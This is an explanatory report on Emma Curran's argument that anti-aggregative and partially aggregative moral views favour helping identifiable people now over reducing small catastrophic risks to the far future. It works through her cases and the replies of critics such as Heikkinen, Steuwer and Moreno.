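# Emma Curran's "Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk"

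## Curran's paper and the ideas it uses

Longtermism is the view that in many important decisions we should choose what most improves the prospects of people in the very far future, perhaps a thousand or a hundred thousand years from now. In *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (2022), Emma J. Curran argues that anyone who refuses to let many small complaints outweigh one grave complaint should usually prefer helping identifiable people now to reducing the risk of a catastrophe for future people. Her reason is that each future person usually has only a very weak complaint, whether we judge an option by what it does to each person's prospects or by the harms that someone or other will end up suffering.

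Curran, then at Cambridge, released the paper in October 2022 through Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. A revised version, *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025), appeared in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* in March 2025. It has the same core argument, but Curran adds replies to two objections and limits her target to arguments from beneficence, meaning our reasons to do good for others. She leaves aside any self-interested reasons to care about the long term. Later that year, she published a chapter called "Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People" in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection from Oxford University Press, where she addresses the worry that her reasoning would also rule out protection against natural disasters. The similarly titled *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (2022), by Alasdair Phillips-Robins, is a separate work that proposes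 changes to how the US federal government assesses catastrophic risks.

Curran grants that future people have the same standing to complain as anyone alive today. Some philosophers doubt this because of the non-identity problem. Our choices affect who will exist, and a person who owes her existence to a choice can hardly say that it made her worse off. Philosophers who think in terms of complaints have often assumed that our duties to the far future depend mostly on how this problem is resolved. Curran replies that even if it is resolved in future people's favor, their complaints could still be too weak to matter much.

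### From an enormous future to an obligation

The case for longtermism starts from the number of people who may live in the future. Curran attributes two estimates to the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. A very conservative calculation gives at least 100 trillion future people, and a more reasonable one gives at least a quadrillion. Both figures are "in expectation", meaning they are averages over possible futures weighted by probability, so even a small chance of a gigantic population raises them a lot.

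The two figures come from different drafts of the same essay. In the 2019 draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill assumed a quadrillion, based on a 1% chance that civilisation lasts another billion years with 10 billion people per century. The 2021 draft gives three estimates. The lowest is 100 trillion (10 billion people per century for a million years, with no settlement of space and no digital minds), and the main one is 10²⁴. The discrepancy doesn't matter for Curran's purposes, because a larger population raises the total at stake without changing how much is at stake for each person.

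If there will be 100 trillion future people, cutting the risk of extinction by even a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. Greaves and MacAskill compare three long-term projects with malaria bednets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100. With 100 trillion future people, asteroid detection (0.00003 lives per $100) and pandemic preparedness (0.02) both fall short of bednets. Only work on AI safety beats them, at 100 lives per $100, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that this estimate is not based on hard quantitative evidence. On their two larger population estimates, all three projects beat bednets. Curran does not contest any of this, and she grants that long-term projects usually do far more good in expectation.

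That is an axiological claim, a claim about what is better or worse. Greaves and MacAskill need a further argument to reach a deontic claim, one about what we are obliged or permitted to do. Their argument is as follows.

1. When a very great deal of value is at stake, no serious side-constraint stands in the way and the chooser's own prerogatives are fairly minor, one ought to pick an option close to the best.
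2. The most important decisions people face today meet all three conditions.
3. So in those decisions one ought to pick an option close to the best.

A side-constraint is a prohibition, such as the one on torture, that holds even when breaking it would do more good. A prerogative is a permission to give one's own life and interests extra weight. The obligation follows from the first premise and the axiological claim that whatever is close to best overall is close to best for the far future. In support of the first premise, Greaves and MacAskill cite the standard complaint against Kant, that he would not allow a lie even to save a friend's life. They also point out that ordinary permissions to enjoy luxuries or stay with one's family seem to lapse in wartime. *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the premise as extremely modest, since even someone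 who thinks certain acts are always wrong can accept it.

Karri Heikkinen thinks this premise is less modest than it looks. Heikkinen's *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views* (2022), a Global Priorities Institute working paper released in July, three months before Curran's, traces the trouble to the premise and calls it the Stakes Principle, after Mogensen's *Staking Our Future*. The principle seems attractive because of examples such as lying to a murderer to save ten people, or killing one person to save thousands. In these examples, each person who gains has at least as much to lose as the person whose right is overridden. Now suppose we could ensure that nobody in the history of the universe ever has a broken nail, but only by leaving one person to die. The total benefit can be as large as anyone likes. The Stakes Principle does not distinguish this case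 from the others, because it takes into account only the total benefit and not how it is spread over people. The examples therefore give someone who rejects adding up small claims no reason to accept the principle.

Greaves and MacAskill anticipated a version of this worry. They reply that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or a citizen deciding whether to vote, can expect to give any particular other person only a tiny benefit, yet in at least some such cases clearly has a duty to act. Heikkinen answers that on the more plausible views, small benefits count until a much graver claim competes with them, so you have a reason to vote but should not do so if it means leaving someone to die. Greaves and MacAskill concede much of this in a footnote, where they note that none of their examples involves passing up a chance to save many identified people. Choices between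 the far future and the present often do involve that, so their reply doesn't settle much.

Heikkinen describes two kinds of choice in which the conflict appears. In the first, Lisa has $1 million for medical treatment and can either save one life or endow a foundation that will cure minor ailments for at least a million people over hundreds of years. In the second, Sarah can give $1 million either to about a thousand very poor households or to AI research that has a very small chance of greatly benefiting an enormous number of future people. Curran's argument is about choices like Sarah's, where each person's possible benefit is large but very unlikely.

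### Late Train and the case against adding up

Curran uses a case she calls Late Train as her main illustration of why someone might refuse to aggregate, that is, to add up different people's complaints so that many small ones can outweigh a large one. A bystander sees a driverless train heading towards an unconscious man on the track. She can pull a lever that brakes the train remotely, which will make all N passengers late, or let the train kill the man. Curran stipulates that the delay has no worse consequences, such as a passenger missing urgent medical care or the economy collapsing.

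It seems clear that the bystander must pull the lever, however large N is. But if inconveniences add up, then for some N the delay does more total harm than the death, and letting the man die would be the better outcome. The axiological response is to deny that any number of small harms could be worse than a death. Curran sets this response aside, partly because she finds it implausible, though she thinks most of her argument would carry over to it. She works with the deontic response, on which letting the man die may well be the better outcome, but the bystander must still save him.

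The intuition about the train is one reason to take that position. Another is what philosophers since John Rawls have called the separateness of persons. No passenger suffers the sum of all the delays, so nobody has a complaint as large as that sum. Curran also draws on Frances Kamm's idea that even weighing lateness against the life of the man on the track disrespects him, because it fails to take seriously what he stands to lose. Philosophers disagree about what this respect requires. Some think the bystander should leave the passengers out of her deliberation altogether, while others think only that their lateness should not be part of her reason for letting the man die.

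Taken strictly, the point about separateness rules out more adding up of harms across people than most people want to rule out. Nobody suffers the sum of ten cases of quadriplegia either, yet many people would save ten strangers from quadriplegia rather than one from death. Those who share the intuition about Late Train mainly disagree about how much adding up to allow.

### Complaints and Voorhoeve's rule

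A person has a complaint against an option if she would be worse off under it than under some alternative, and her complaint is as strong as her loss is large. Some authors say "claim" instead. Two complaints compete when no option satisfies both.

On a non-aggregative view, we never add up complaints. We consider each affected person's position in turn, compare individual complaints in pairs, and choose the option that leaves the strongest remaining complaint as weak as possible. The best-known example is T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the theory that an act is right if it is permitted by principles that no one could reasonably reject. Such views don't have to treat saving five people and saving one as equally good choices. Several philosophers, including Scanlon, have tried to explain without aggregation why we should save the greater number when everyone faces the same harm.

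A partially aggregative view allows some adding up. Curran works from a broad sketch of the rule that Alex Voorhoeve first proposed, which goes in steps:

1. List everyone's complaints, with the strength of each.
2. Compare each complaint with the strongest one that competes with it. If it is strong enough by comparison, it is relevant. If not, drop it.
3. For each option, add up the relevant complaints that it would satisfy, weighted by strength.
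4. Choose the option with the largest sum.

Suppose death has a strength of 1, quadriplegia 0.6 and lateness 0.00001. Quadriplegia is close enough to death to be relevant, so ten people facing it have a combined weight of 6, against 1 for the person facing death, and we should save the ten. In Late Train, the passengers drop out at step 2, before anything is summed, so it makes no difference that ten million of them would have summed to 100.

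Voorhoeve sets the rule's limit on which complaints are relevant by appealing to the agent-relative prerogative, our permission to give our own lives and interests more weight than an impartial view would. I may keep my own life even if giving it up would produce a better outcome, but I must put up with a sore throat if that would save a stranger. Voorhoeve applies the same idea to people who compete for someone else's help. If my loss is so much smaller than yours that it would be wrong for me to avoid it by letting you suffer yours, then I shouldn't press my complaint against yours, and mine is irrelevant. Other partially aggregative views differ in detail, and on some of them relevant complaints balance one another instead of being summed, but Curran thinks these differences don't affect her cases.

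This report uses "anti-aggregative" for both families of view. Sore throats and deaths are easy to rank, but it is much less obvious how to rank a one-in-a-million chance of death. Curran needs a distinction about risk to do that.

### Ex ante and ex post

An *ex ante* judgment of an option considers how it affects each particular person's prospects. An *ex post* judgment considers the harms that someone will suffer, whoever that turns out to be. Curran explains the difference by how we pick people out. A name such as "Caspar" refers to the same man whatever happens, while a description such as "the person who would die without treatment" refers to different people depending on what happens. Ex ante complaints belong to people picked out by name, and ex post complaints belong to people picked out by description.

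The 2022 paper illustrates this with Dose Distribution, a case that Curran adapts from Norman Daniels and leaves out of the 2025 article. We have five doses of a medicine. Bernard has a deadly disease. With all five doses he will almost certainly recover, and without them he will almost certainly die. Caspar, Donald, Elizabeth, Frances and Gerald are healthy, but exactly one of them will develop the disease, and nobody can tell which. One dose each would protect all five.

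Ex ante, Bernard has a complaint of nearly full strength, while each of the five has a complaint about a one-in-five risk of death. Compared individually, Bernard's complaint is much the strongest. Ex post, Bernard's complaint of death looks equal to that of whoever would fall ill. The expected number of deaths is the same either way, so simple addition cannot explain why the two perspectives differ.

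Suppose instead that there is a 60% chance that one of the five falls ill and a 40% chance that none does. Ex post, we discount the complaint of the person who would die by 40%, because vaccination lowers the chance of that death by 60 percentage points rather than 100. Without this discount, even the remotest chance of killing someone would take priority over any amount of convenience. Ex ante, each of the five faces a 12% risk.

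In a further variant, each of the five runs a separate one-in-five risk, so any number of them might die. Ex post there are then five complaints, each discounted by a different probability. The chance of at least one death is about 67%, of at least two about 26%, and of at least three about 6%. The chances of at least four deaths and of all five are each below 1%. These chances still sum to one expected death, but the strongest complaint is only two thirds as strong as Bernard's.

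Philosophers disagree about which perspective is correct. The ex post one fits the thought that what matters is whether somebody dies, not whether we can name the victim beforehand. Heikkinen prefers the ex ante one and supports it with a simplified case from Johann Frick. A million children will die unless all of them get the same vaccine. Vaccine A fails in 1% of cases, and nobody knows which. Vaccine B always works against the disease but kills 10,000 children who carry a gene that doctors have already identified. Ten thousand die either way, so the ex post view favors neither vaccine, yet A seems clearly right. But taken to its extreme, the ex ante view would have us sacrifice any number of unidentified people to save one identified person. Frick avoids this by making the strongest individual claim only one part of what makes an act right.

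Combining the two distinctions gives four positions. Applied to Dose Distribution, with certain death at strength 1 and Bernard's complaint rounded up to it, they come out like this:

| Position | Original case | 60% variant |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, non-aggregative | Bernard (1 against 0.2) | Bernard (1 against 0.12) |
| Ex ante, partially aggregative | Bernard if a one-in-five risk is irrelevant to near-certain death; otherwise a tie | Bernard (1 against 0.6 at most) |
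| Ex post, non-aggregative | Tie (1 against 1) | Bernard (1 against 0.6) |
| Ex post, partially aggregative | Tie (1 against 1) | Bernard (1 against 0.6 at most) |

Curran acknowledges that philosophers had already noticed that long-term projects fare badly on the ex ante non-aggregative position. Showing the same for the other three positions takes more argument, which she makes using the example of Arthur, a philanthropist who can pay to treat ten dying patients or give the money to AI research.

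## The ten patients and the AI research donation

In a case Curran calls Catastrophic Risk, Arthur has enough money for one of two projects. He can pay for a procedure for ten patients who have run out of other treatments. Without it they will certainly die, and with it they will almost certainly all survive. He can instead fund research on AI security. Advisers have told him that a country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of an AI-related catastrophe that would kill everyone in it, and that his donation would lower the risk to five in ten million.

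The donation lowers the risk of death by 0.0000005 for each of 100 million people, so it saves 50 lives in expectation, while the medical treatment saves ten. Curran thinks choices between the present and the far future usually look like this. We are bad at influencing events thousands of years away, so long-term projects tend to improve each future person's prospects only slightly, while some short-term projects are nearly certain to work.

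### One patient against one citizen

Ex ante, each patient has a complaint of almost full strength, since the treatment takes him from certain death to near-certain survival. Curran overstates a citizen's complaint when she describes it as one about a one-in-a-million risk of death. She measures a complaint by the difference an option makes to someone's expected well-being, and the donation only halves the risk, so the complaint is equivalent to a one-in-two-million risk of death. A patient's complaint is therefore about two million times as strong as a citizen's, and correcting this slip would slightly strengthen her case.

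Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* avoids the problem with a similar case called Chancy Treatment. The choice is between an inexpensive pill that would eliminate a 0.005% risk of fatal disease for each of 100 million people and a treatment that is 99.999% certain to cure one man. The pill would save 5,000 lives in expectation, yet the one man has by far the strongest complaint.

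On a non-aggregative view, Arthur only needs to compare one patient with one citizen, so Curran writes in the 2022 paper that he must fund the treatment if he funds either project. On a partially aggregative view, he must also decide whether a citizen's tiny risk of death is relevant to a patient's near-certain death. If it is, the citizens' complaints add up to 50 deaths and outweigh the patients' ten. If not, he excludes the citizens' complaints before adding anything up.

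Philosophers have written little about how to test relevance. One test Curran suggests is whether the reasons for not adding up complaints apply here, and she thinks they do. No citizen experiences the sum of 100 million slight changes in prospects, just as no passenger in Late Train experiences the sum of all the delays. It also seems disrespectful to a dying patient to weigh such slight risks against her life.

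The comparison with lateness is weaker than it looks, because many small risks of death can mean that some people will die. Curran replies that this matters only ex post, and grants that from that perspective we expect many people to die without the research. That would be true if the citizens faced separate risks, but in Arthur's case they don't, and her own ex post argument depends on the risks not being separate.

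### The Sacrifice Test and the choking child

Curran's second argument starts from the agent-relative prerogative. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, named his rule "Aggregate Relevant Claims". Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, proposes that we count a person's claim if and only if we could sympathize with her desire to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. The prerogative belongs to the people who make the complaints. Arthur isn't in danger himself, and the prerogative doesn't permit him to favor his own projects or the people he cares about. He uses it only to decide which complaints count, by asking whether a citizen could permissibly protect herself at a patient's expense.

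Curran turns this into the Sacrifice Test. Suppose A can prevent B from suffering harm y, but only by suffering harm x herself. A complaint against x is relevant to a competing complaint against y only if A may refuse to make this sacrifice. A sore throat fails the test when the competing harm is death, while quadriplegia presumably passes. The test gives only a necessary condition for relevance, so a complaint that passes could still be irrelevant for some other reason.

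Curran applies the test to risks with a case called Risky Rescue. Harry sees a child across the road choking on a sweet. Nobody else is around, and without his help the child will probably die. If he crosses, there is a very small risk that a car will hit and kill him. Curran expects most people to agree that he must cross. If he must, then a tiny risk of death fails the test against a large one, and the citizens' complaints are as irrelevant to the patients' complaints as headaches would be.

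Some people have told Curran that they might judge differently in a more abstract case, where the only way to save someone from choking is to enter a lottery with a low chance of death. She isn't sure she agrees, and she gives more weight to how people judge everyday risks, especially if a theory is meant for practical use. That seems fair, although everyday cases also have distracting features. Harry is the only person who can help, the child is right in front of him, and most of us cross roads for much worse reasons. On the other hand, his risk on a dangerous road is presumably well above five in ten million, so even someone who would excuse Harry might not excuse a citizen.

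### If each citizen faced a separate risk

A longtermist who won't add up slight complaints could turn to the ex post view, but Curran warns that this view has its own problems. In one example from Curran's chapter, a disease will kill exactly one of a million people, and a pill would prevent the death but give everyone nausea. Ex post, the person who would die has a far stronger complaint than anyone with nausea. The view therefore implies that we should give everyone the pill, even though each person, given the odds, would be better off running the risk.

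A longtermist who accepts that might argue that funding the research leaves 40 fewer complaints of death. If Arthur treats the patients, 100 citizens will die in expectation. If he funds the research, 50 citizens and the ten patients will. Curran accepts this reasoning for a variant in which each citizen has a separate one-in-a-million risk. For simplicity she speaks of fifty complaints of death, but she adds in a footnote that there are really 100 million, each discounted at a different rate.

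She doesn't calculate the rates, but they are easy to find. With so many people and so small a risk, the number of deaths follows roughly a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare and independent events. Its mean is 100 without the donation and 50 with it. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, suggests ranking people in each possible outcome from the worst off to the best off, so that "the 75th worst off" may be a different person in each. The 75th complaint is then about whether at least 75 people die. In general:

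strength of the kth complaint = P(at least k deaths without the donation) − P(at least k deaths with it)

| Complaint | Chance of that many deaths without the donation | With the donation | Strength of the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 0 |
| 50th | almost 100% | 52% | 48% |
| 75th | over 99% | under 0.1% | over 99% |
| 100th | 51% | almost 0 | 51% |
| 125th | about 1% | almost 0 | about 1% |

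The first complaint has almost no strength because somebody will die whatever Arthur does. But the complaints from roughly the 60th to the 87th each have at least 90% of their full strength. The strengths of all the complaints add up to 50, because summing the chance of at least k deaths over every k gives the expected number of deaths.

These strong complaints are clearly relevant to the patients' complaints, so on a partially aggregative view Arthur should fund the research. More than two dozen citizens have such strong complaints, enough to outweigh the ten patients' complaints even if he ignores all the other citizens. On a non-aggregative view, the strongest complaint any citizen has is about equal to a patient's, so the decision depends on whatever reason the view offers for saving the greater number.

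### If everyone dies or nobody does

In Curran's own version of the case, the catastrophe kills either all 100 million citizens or none of them. She thinks the same is true, or close to true, of many risks that longtermists want to reduce, including pandemics, global warming and s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale). Her other examples include asteroid strikes and supervolcano eruptions, which either happen or don't.

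Since all the citizens share one fate, every complaint on the ranked list has the same strength. Whatever k is, the chance of at least k deaths falls from 0.0001% to 0.00005%. The 100 million complaints, each worth 0.00005% of a certain death, also add up to 50 certain deaths, but each is exactly as weak as the ex ante complaints. Steuwer points out about a similar case that when everyone shares the same fate, it makes no difference whether we pick people out by name or by how badly off they end up. On a non-aggregative view, then, Arthur must again treat the patients.

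Richard Y Chappell, in a comment on *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the 2022 paper, asked why outcomes that never happen should give anyone an ex post complaint. He suggested that since either 100 million people die or none do, perhaps the verdict should depend on which happens. The reply was that Arthur has to decide beforehand. In this sense of "ex post", Arthur considers how he could justify himself in each possible outcome.

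That leaves the partially aggregative view, on which Arthur would fund the research if he could add up the citizens' complaints. Curran's main objection to adding them up is about what he could tell the patients. If the risks were independent, he could say that by saving them he would expect to let about fifty other people die. Here he is almost certain that nobody would die because he saved them, so he also doesn't expect any real person to suffer the harm behind the total of 50. The Sacrifice Test gives the same answer as before, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a five-in-ten-million increase in her own chance of death. Both arguments assume that Arthur discounts the complaints before he asks which are relevant, and some of Curran's critics would reverse the order.

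The point about justification depends on what Arthur can "reasonably expect", and Curran doesn't say how probable a rescue must be before he can expect it. This omission hardly matters when the odds are five in ten million, but it would matter a good deal if his donation had, say, a one-in-three chance of preventing the catastrophe.

### Equal expected losses

The two versions of the case have the same expected number of deaths but get opposite verdicts, so Curran has to reject a principle that Steuwer calls Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss. Under this principle, we should treat two cases alike if they have the same expected loss and differ only in how the losses are spread over the possible outcomes. Curran rejects the principle by name in the 2022 paper and keeps the reasoning without the name in the 2025 article. In her view, expected numbers have no moral importance in themselves.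 They are a useful guide when they match what we actually expect to happen, because what we actually expect determines how we can justify ourselves to the people we don't help.

Steuwer had already found the conflict with a pair of cases, Guns and Gas. In both, a government can avert a disaster either in a way that makes one man lose his leg or in a way that gives each of 40 million Californians a one-in-forty-million risk of death. In Guns the risks are independent, so there is a 63% chance that at least one Californian dies. In Gas either all of them die or none do. The expected number of Californian deaths is one in both cases, but the strongest discounted complaint is worth 63% of a death in Guns and only one forty-millionth of a death in Gas.

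To treat the cases alike, we would have to add up the complaints in Gas. Steuwer can't find a good way to allow adding them up without also letting the annoyance of millions of football fans, who each miss fifteen minutes of a match, outweigh the agony of one man receiving electric shocks.

This supports Curran, but Steuwer thinks giving up the principle has drawbacks. Without it, preventing the first death in an outcome matters more than preventing any further death, although dying is just as bad for a person however many others die with her. Defenders of the ex post view also often object that the ex ante view neglects victims whom nobody can identify, but in cases like Gas their own view does too. What Arthur can say to the patients may explain why the two versions of his choice feel different, but it does little to answer the first worry, since a citizen who dies along with her whole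 country loses everything she would have lost by dying alone.

Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, rejects the principle for another reason. Suppose you must either fire a revolver at someone, with one bullet in its six chambers, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. The expected loss is the same. Zameska argues that a contractualist should destroy the box, because we owe justification to actual people and the box may be empty. This argument applies to a version of the ex post view that doesn't discount complaints by probability, so it doesn't support Curran's sums. It might still be a problem for longtermists, since we can't be certain that anyone will be alive in a hundred thousand years.

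### Living citizens and people who may never exist

Arthur's citizens are already alive, and they will be the same people whatever he does. Neither is true of people in the far future. Curran sets the non-identity problem aside and gives future people the same complaints as the living. She also assumes that the size of the future population is fixed, though she admits that most projects that shape the far future will change that size, and that a complete contractualist account would have to deal with this.

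If a catastrophe would make future lives worse without changing their number, these assumptions favor longtermists. They give each future person a complaint she might not otherwise have, but that complaint is still weak.

Extinction is harder to fit into Arthur's case. The people alive at the time would lose their lives, and the case represents them well. But much of the longtermist argument for preventing extinction rests on the trillions of people who would otherwise never be born, and a case with a fixed population leaves them out. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can be worse off for never having existed. If nobody can, these people have no complaints, and even if they can, their complaints are very weak. Ex ante, they are much weaker than those of Arthur's citizens, because any particular possible person will almost certainly never be conceived even if humanity survives. Ex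 post, they are discounted as heavily as everyone else's.

So including the unborn wouldn't give Arthur a stronger complaint to set against the patients'. The comparison leaves out the thought that the end of humanity would be a terrible loss even if it were no particular person's loss. Scanlon's contractualism doesn't allow anyone to reject a principle on such impersonal grounds, and Curran relies on that restriction. But someone could refuse to let lateness outweigh a life and still think extinction is impersonally bad, which would give them a reason to prevent it that Curran hasn't weighed.

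Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, reaches a similar conclusion from a stricter starting point. On her view, what matters is who has the strongest claim, and numbers never count in themselves, so if we can save either five people or one, we should toss a coin. Ex ante, this gives the far future no advantage, because Moreno discounts claims by the chance that our help will work. Without that discount, the view would seem to favor the far future, because most people will live then, probably including the person with the most to gain from our help.

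Ex post, Moreno finds that the answer depends on whether the risks are independent. If we cut the risk that a ship with 1,000 people on board will sink by 0.001, there is one chance in a thousand that we save anybody. If we cut each of 1,000 patients' separate risks of death by 0.001, the chance of saving at least one of them is over 60%. She thinks extinction risks and AI alignment are like the ship, since they affect all later generations at once.

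Moreno counts the non-existence of later generations as part of what is at stake, which Curran's fixed population rules out. This is hard to reconcile with her own starting point, that an outcome can be better or worse only from some person's perspective, because people who never exist have no perspective. She tentatively favors focusing on the near to medium term, perhaps the next few centuries, when there will be many more people than are alive now and we may still have a fair chance of helping them. She would also support work against extinction where it has a good enough chance of success.

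## Whether the argument also rules out protection against natural disasters

In the 2025 article, Curran describes three conclusions a reader might draw. Someone who is sure about Late Train can give up longtermism, at least as far as it rests on beneficence. Someone who is sure about longtermism can run the argument in reverse and count it as further evidence against anti-aggregative views, because they are too insensitive to how much is at stake. Read that way, the article is about aggregation, and long-term projects just supply a handy counterexample. Or perhaps neither side gives way. Curran still thinks that a plausible theory must tell us to save the man on the track, and that it must at least permit us to work on catastrophic risks, but there may be no theory that consistently does both. (Tomi Francis defends one candidate, a view on which small risks of death still count.)

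The argument applies whenever a project slightly lowers a risk that many people share, no matter how far in the future those people live. Governments pay for many projects like that, which makes it more tempting to reject one of the argument's premises than to accept its conclusion.

### A volcano and a patient

Curran addresses this problem with a case called Natural Disaster. A volcano above a city of 10 million people has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing everyone there. An expensive engineering project would remove the danger. In a faraway city, a man named Donald will die of an illness unless he gets an expensive treatment. We can't afford both.

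The engineering project saves 5,000 lives in expectation. But each resident's complaint is based on only a one-in-2,000 chance of death, so Donald's complaint is about 2,000 times as strong. The ex post perspective doesn't strengthen the residents' complaints, because either the whole city dies or nobody does. The gap between Donald's complaint and a resident's is a thousand times smaller than the one between Arthur's patients and the citizens in the AI case, but any clear gap is enough for a non-aggregative view to require that we treat Donald.

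A partially aggregative view is slightly more favorable to protecting the residents. Under the Sacrifice Test, their complaints are irrelevant if a person would have to accept a one-in-2,000 risk of death to save a stranger. It is much less obvious that a person would have to accept that risk than a risk of five in ten million.

Most people think a government should deal with the volcano, even if this takes some money away from patients like Donald. Curran agrees that the opposite verdict is very hard to accept and would count against contractualism as a practical guide. She offers two defences, but both are ex post, so they don't help someone who judges options ex ante. The ex ante view also has trouble with ordinary public health, because many health programs resemble the pill in Chancy Treatment, which that view rejects in favour of saving a single dying man.

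### Buying one ticket or thousands

Curran's first defence is to judge a whole program of disaster protection instead of each project in it. In a case she calls Lottery, you can either save one life or receive a ticket in a lottery with N tickets. If your ticket wins, it saves 100,000 lives. When N is large but below 100,000, the ticket saves more lives in expectation, but it will probably save nobody. On an ex post view, you should save the one person.

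In Grand Lottery, you can either save X lives or receive one ticket in each of X such lotteries. If the lotteries are independent and each ticket has a 1/N chance of winning, your chance of winning at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^X. If N is 10,000, that chance is 63% with 10,000 lotteries and 90% with about 23,000. With enough lotteries, you can reasonably expect to save 100,000 people, and their complaints are then nearly as strong as those of the people you let die. Curran thinks a government's disaster protection program is similar, because a country that builds hundreds of flood barriers can be confident that some will prove useful, even though any one of them may never do so.

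Curran doubts that longtermists can use this reasoning. She argues that their projects change the odds so little that a program would need an impossible number of them, and the formula supports this.

| Chance that one project saves lives | Projects needed for a 63% chance of at least one success | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (the volcano) | 2,000 | 4,600 | 9,200 |
| 0.01% (a lottery with 10,000 tickets) | 10,000 | 23,000 | 46,000 |
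| 0.00005% (Arthur's donation) | 2 million | 4.6 million | 9.2 million |

Arthur couldn't reach 4.6 million by repeating the same donation. The country's total risk is one in a million, so no number of donations can lower it by more than that. He would need 4.6 million separate countries of the same size, with 460 trillion people in total.

The volcano example is also a problem, because far fewer than 4,600 cities of 10 million people lie below volcanoes. A program that we expect to save lives must therefore protect mostly against more common disasters, such as floods and earthquakes. The volcano project raises the program's chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points.

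That makes one difficulty Curran admits look serious. If a program is justified because we expect it to save lives, we can add a useless project to it and the enlarged program will still be justified. She requires only that the addition not raise the death toll so much that we stop expecting the program to save lives, and that it not give other people complaints as numerous and as strong as those in the program's favor. A project that contributes nothing can easily meet both conditions.

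Another difficulty arises when a program is not certain to save lives. A 70% chance of doing so seems well worth having, but a complaint of death discounted by 30% is weaker than Donald's, so on a non-aggregative view he still comes first. Curran suggests that a contractualist could accept this, since the defence still covers the cases that would be most embarrassing to lose. Alternatively, the contractualist could allow partial aggregation, on which complaints at 70% strength are presumably relevant to Donald's and would outweigh it if there were enough of them.

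It is also unclear why we should judge the whole program rather than each project. Curran notes that ex post justifications don't decompose, meaning that a set of actions can be justified even when no single action in it is. Philosophers usually count this against the ex post view, but Curran relies on it. However, a government that decides on one project at a time will treat Donald every time and never build anything, while a government that votes on the whole budget at once will build everything, even though both face the same volcano and the same Donald.

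Arthur could then describe his donation as a small part of a worldwide effort to make AI safe. If that effort is likely to save lives, his donation meets Curran's two conditions, because it leaves only ten people to die. The ten patients have a good reply: the effort would go almost exactly as well without his money. I would count that reply as decisive, except that Donald can say the same about the volcano. So if being part of a larger program is enough, it may justify Arthur's donation, and if it isn't, it doesn't justify protecting the city.

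### Protection that works but is rarely needed

Curran's other defence applies to single projects and depends on why their chance of saving anyone is small. Earthquake-resistant buildings and city evacuation plans work, and their chance of saving lives in a given year is low only because disasters are rare. The longer we wait, the likelier it is that a disaster will strike and these measures will save lives. Curran argues that efforts to shape the far future have a low chance of success because we can't reliably control what happens thousands of years from now, and waiting longer doesn't improve that chance.

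Curran doesn't say what period the volcano's 0.05% chance covers. If the chance is annual, the engineering work would have to last about 4,600 years to have a 90% chance of saving the city. She accepts the odd consequence that an ex post contractualist can favor some long-term projects, provided they reliably protect against a harm that is very likely to happen eventually.

The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't separate natural disasters from the risks that worry longtermists. A proven system for deflecting asteroids would be dependable and rarely needed, like an earthquake-proof building, yet Curran lists asteroids among the catastrophic risks. The distinction also groups Arthur's donation with the earthquake-proof building. The donation halves the risk of an AI catastrophe, and its effect is tiny only because the catastrophe was so unlikely to begin with.

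In the 2025 article, Curran considers the objection that many real risks are much higher than the one in a million in her case. She replies that the strength of a person's complaint depends on how much we lower the risk, not on how high it was. Cutting a 20% risk by one in two million gives each person the same complaint as halving a risk of one in a million. A high existing risk therefore helps the longtermist only if we can reduce it substantially, and she thinks we usually can't do that for the very far future.

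Curran notes that some long-term projects, such as leaving money in trust, may have a good chance of working, and her argument doesn't apply to those. She also allows that if the people at risk can expect to be very badly off, perhaps we should give extra weight to improving their lives, even slightly. This extra weight seems unlikely to make up for a difference of two million to one, particularly as the patients face certain death and are about as badly off as anyone. It might matter more if future people faced something far worse than death.

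### How much AI safety work lowers the risk

Whether we can substantially reduce AI risk is an empirical question, and no sound measurement settles it. The closest evidence is a survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 how likely various AI risks were to cause a catastrophe within five years. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5% if governments and companies added no new safeguards and still above 10% if they adopted "pragmatic mitigations", a reduction of less than 12 percentage points.

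A catastrophe in this survey could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or severe damage to democracy, so the figures aren't chances of mass death. Saeri and colleagues describe them as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much protection a given amount of safety research provides.

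Still, suppose a worldwide effort did lower the chance of some deadly catastrophe by ten percentage points. Ex post, each victim's complaint would be a tenth as strong as a dying patient's, and 200,000 times as strong as a citizen's in Arthur's case. On a non-aggregative view, the patient would still come first. On a partially aggregative view, the victims might well win, because surely nobody has to accept a one-in-ten chance of death to save a stranger, and so the victims' complaints would pass the Sacrifice Test. But most of these victims are alive today, so this would be a case for AI safety more than for longtermism.

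### Where the money should go

Curran recommends projects that are almost certain to succeed for people who judge options ex ante and still want to help the far future. Besides trusts, she mentions speeding up progress by paying for research, health and literacy. If living conditions keep improving, bringing progress forward by five years makes everyone afterwards a little better off. But because each person's benefit is small, these complaints are weak too, even though the benefit is likely. A trust could avoid that problem by concentrating on a few people in great need, if it lasted long enough to reach them.

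Ex post, a project must make a large difference to the chance that a group of people is harmed or helped. This excludes any attempt to remove a risk that is already tiny. Curran counts this as an advantage because it blocks Pascal's Mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger gets your money by promising an astronomical payoff, even though you think the promise is almost certainly a lie.

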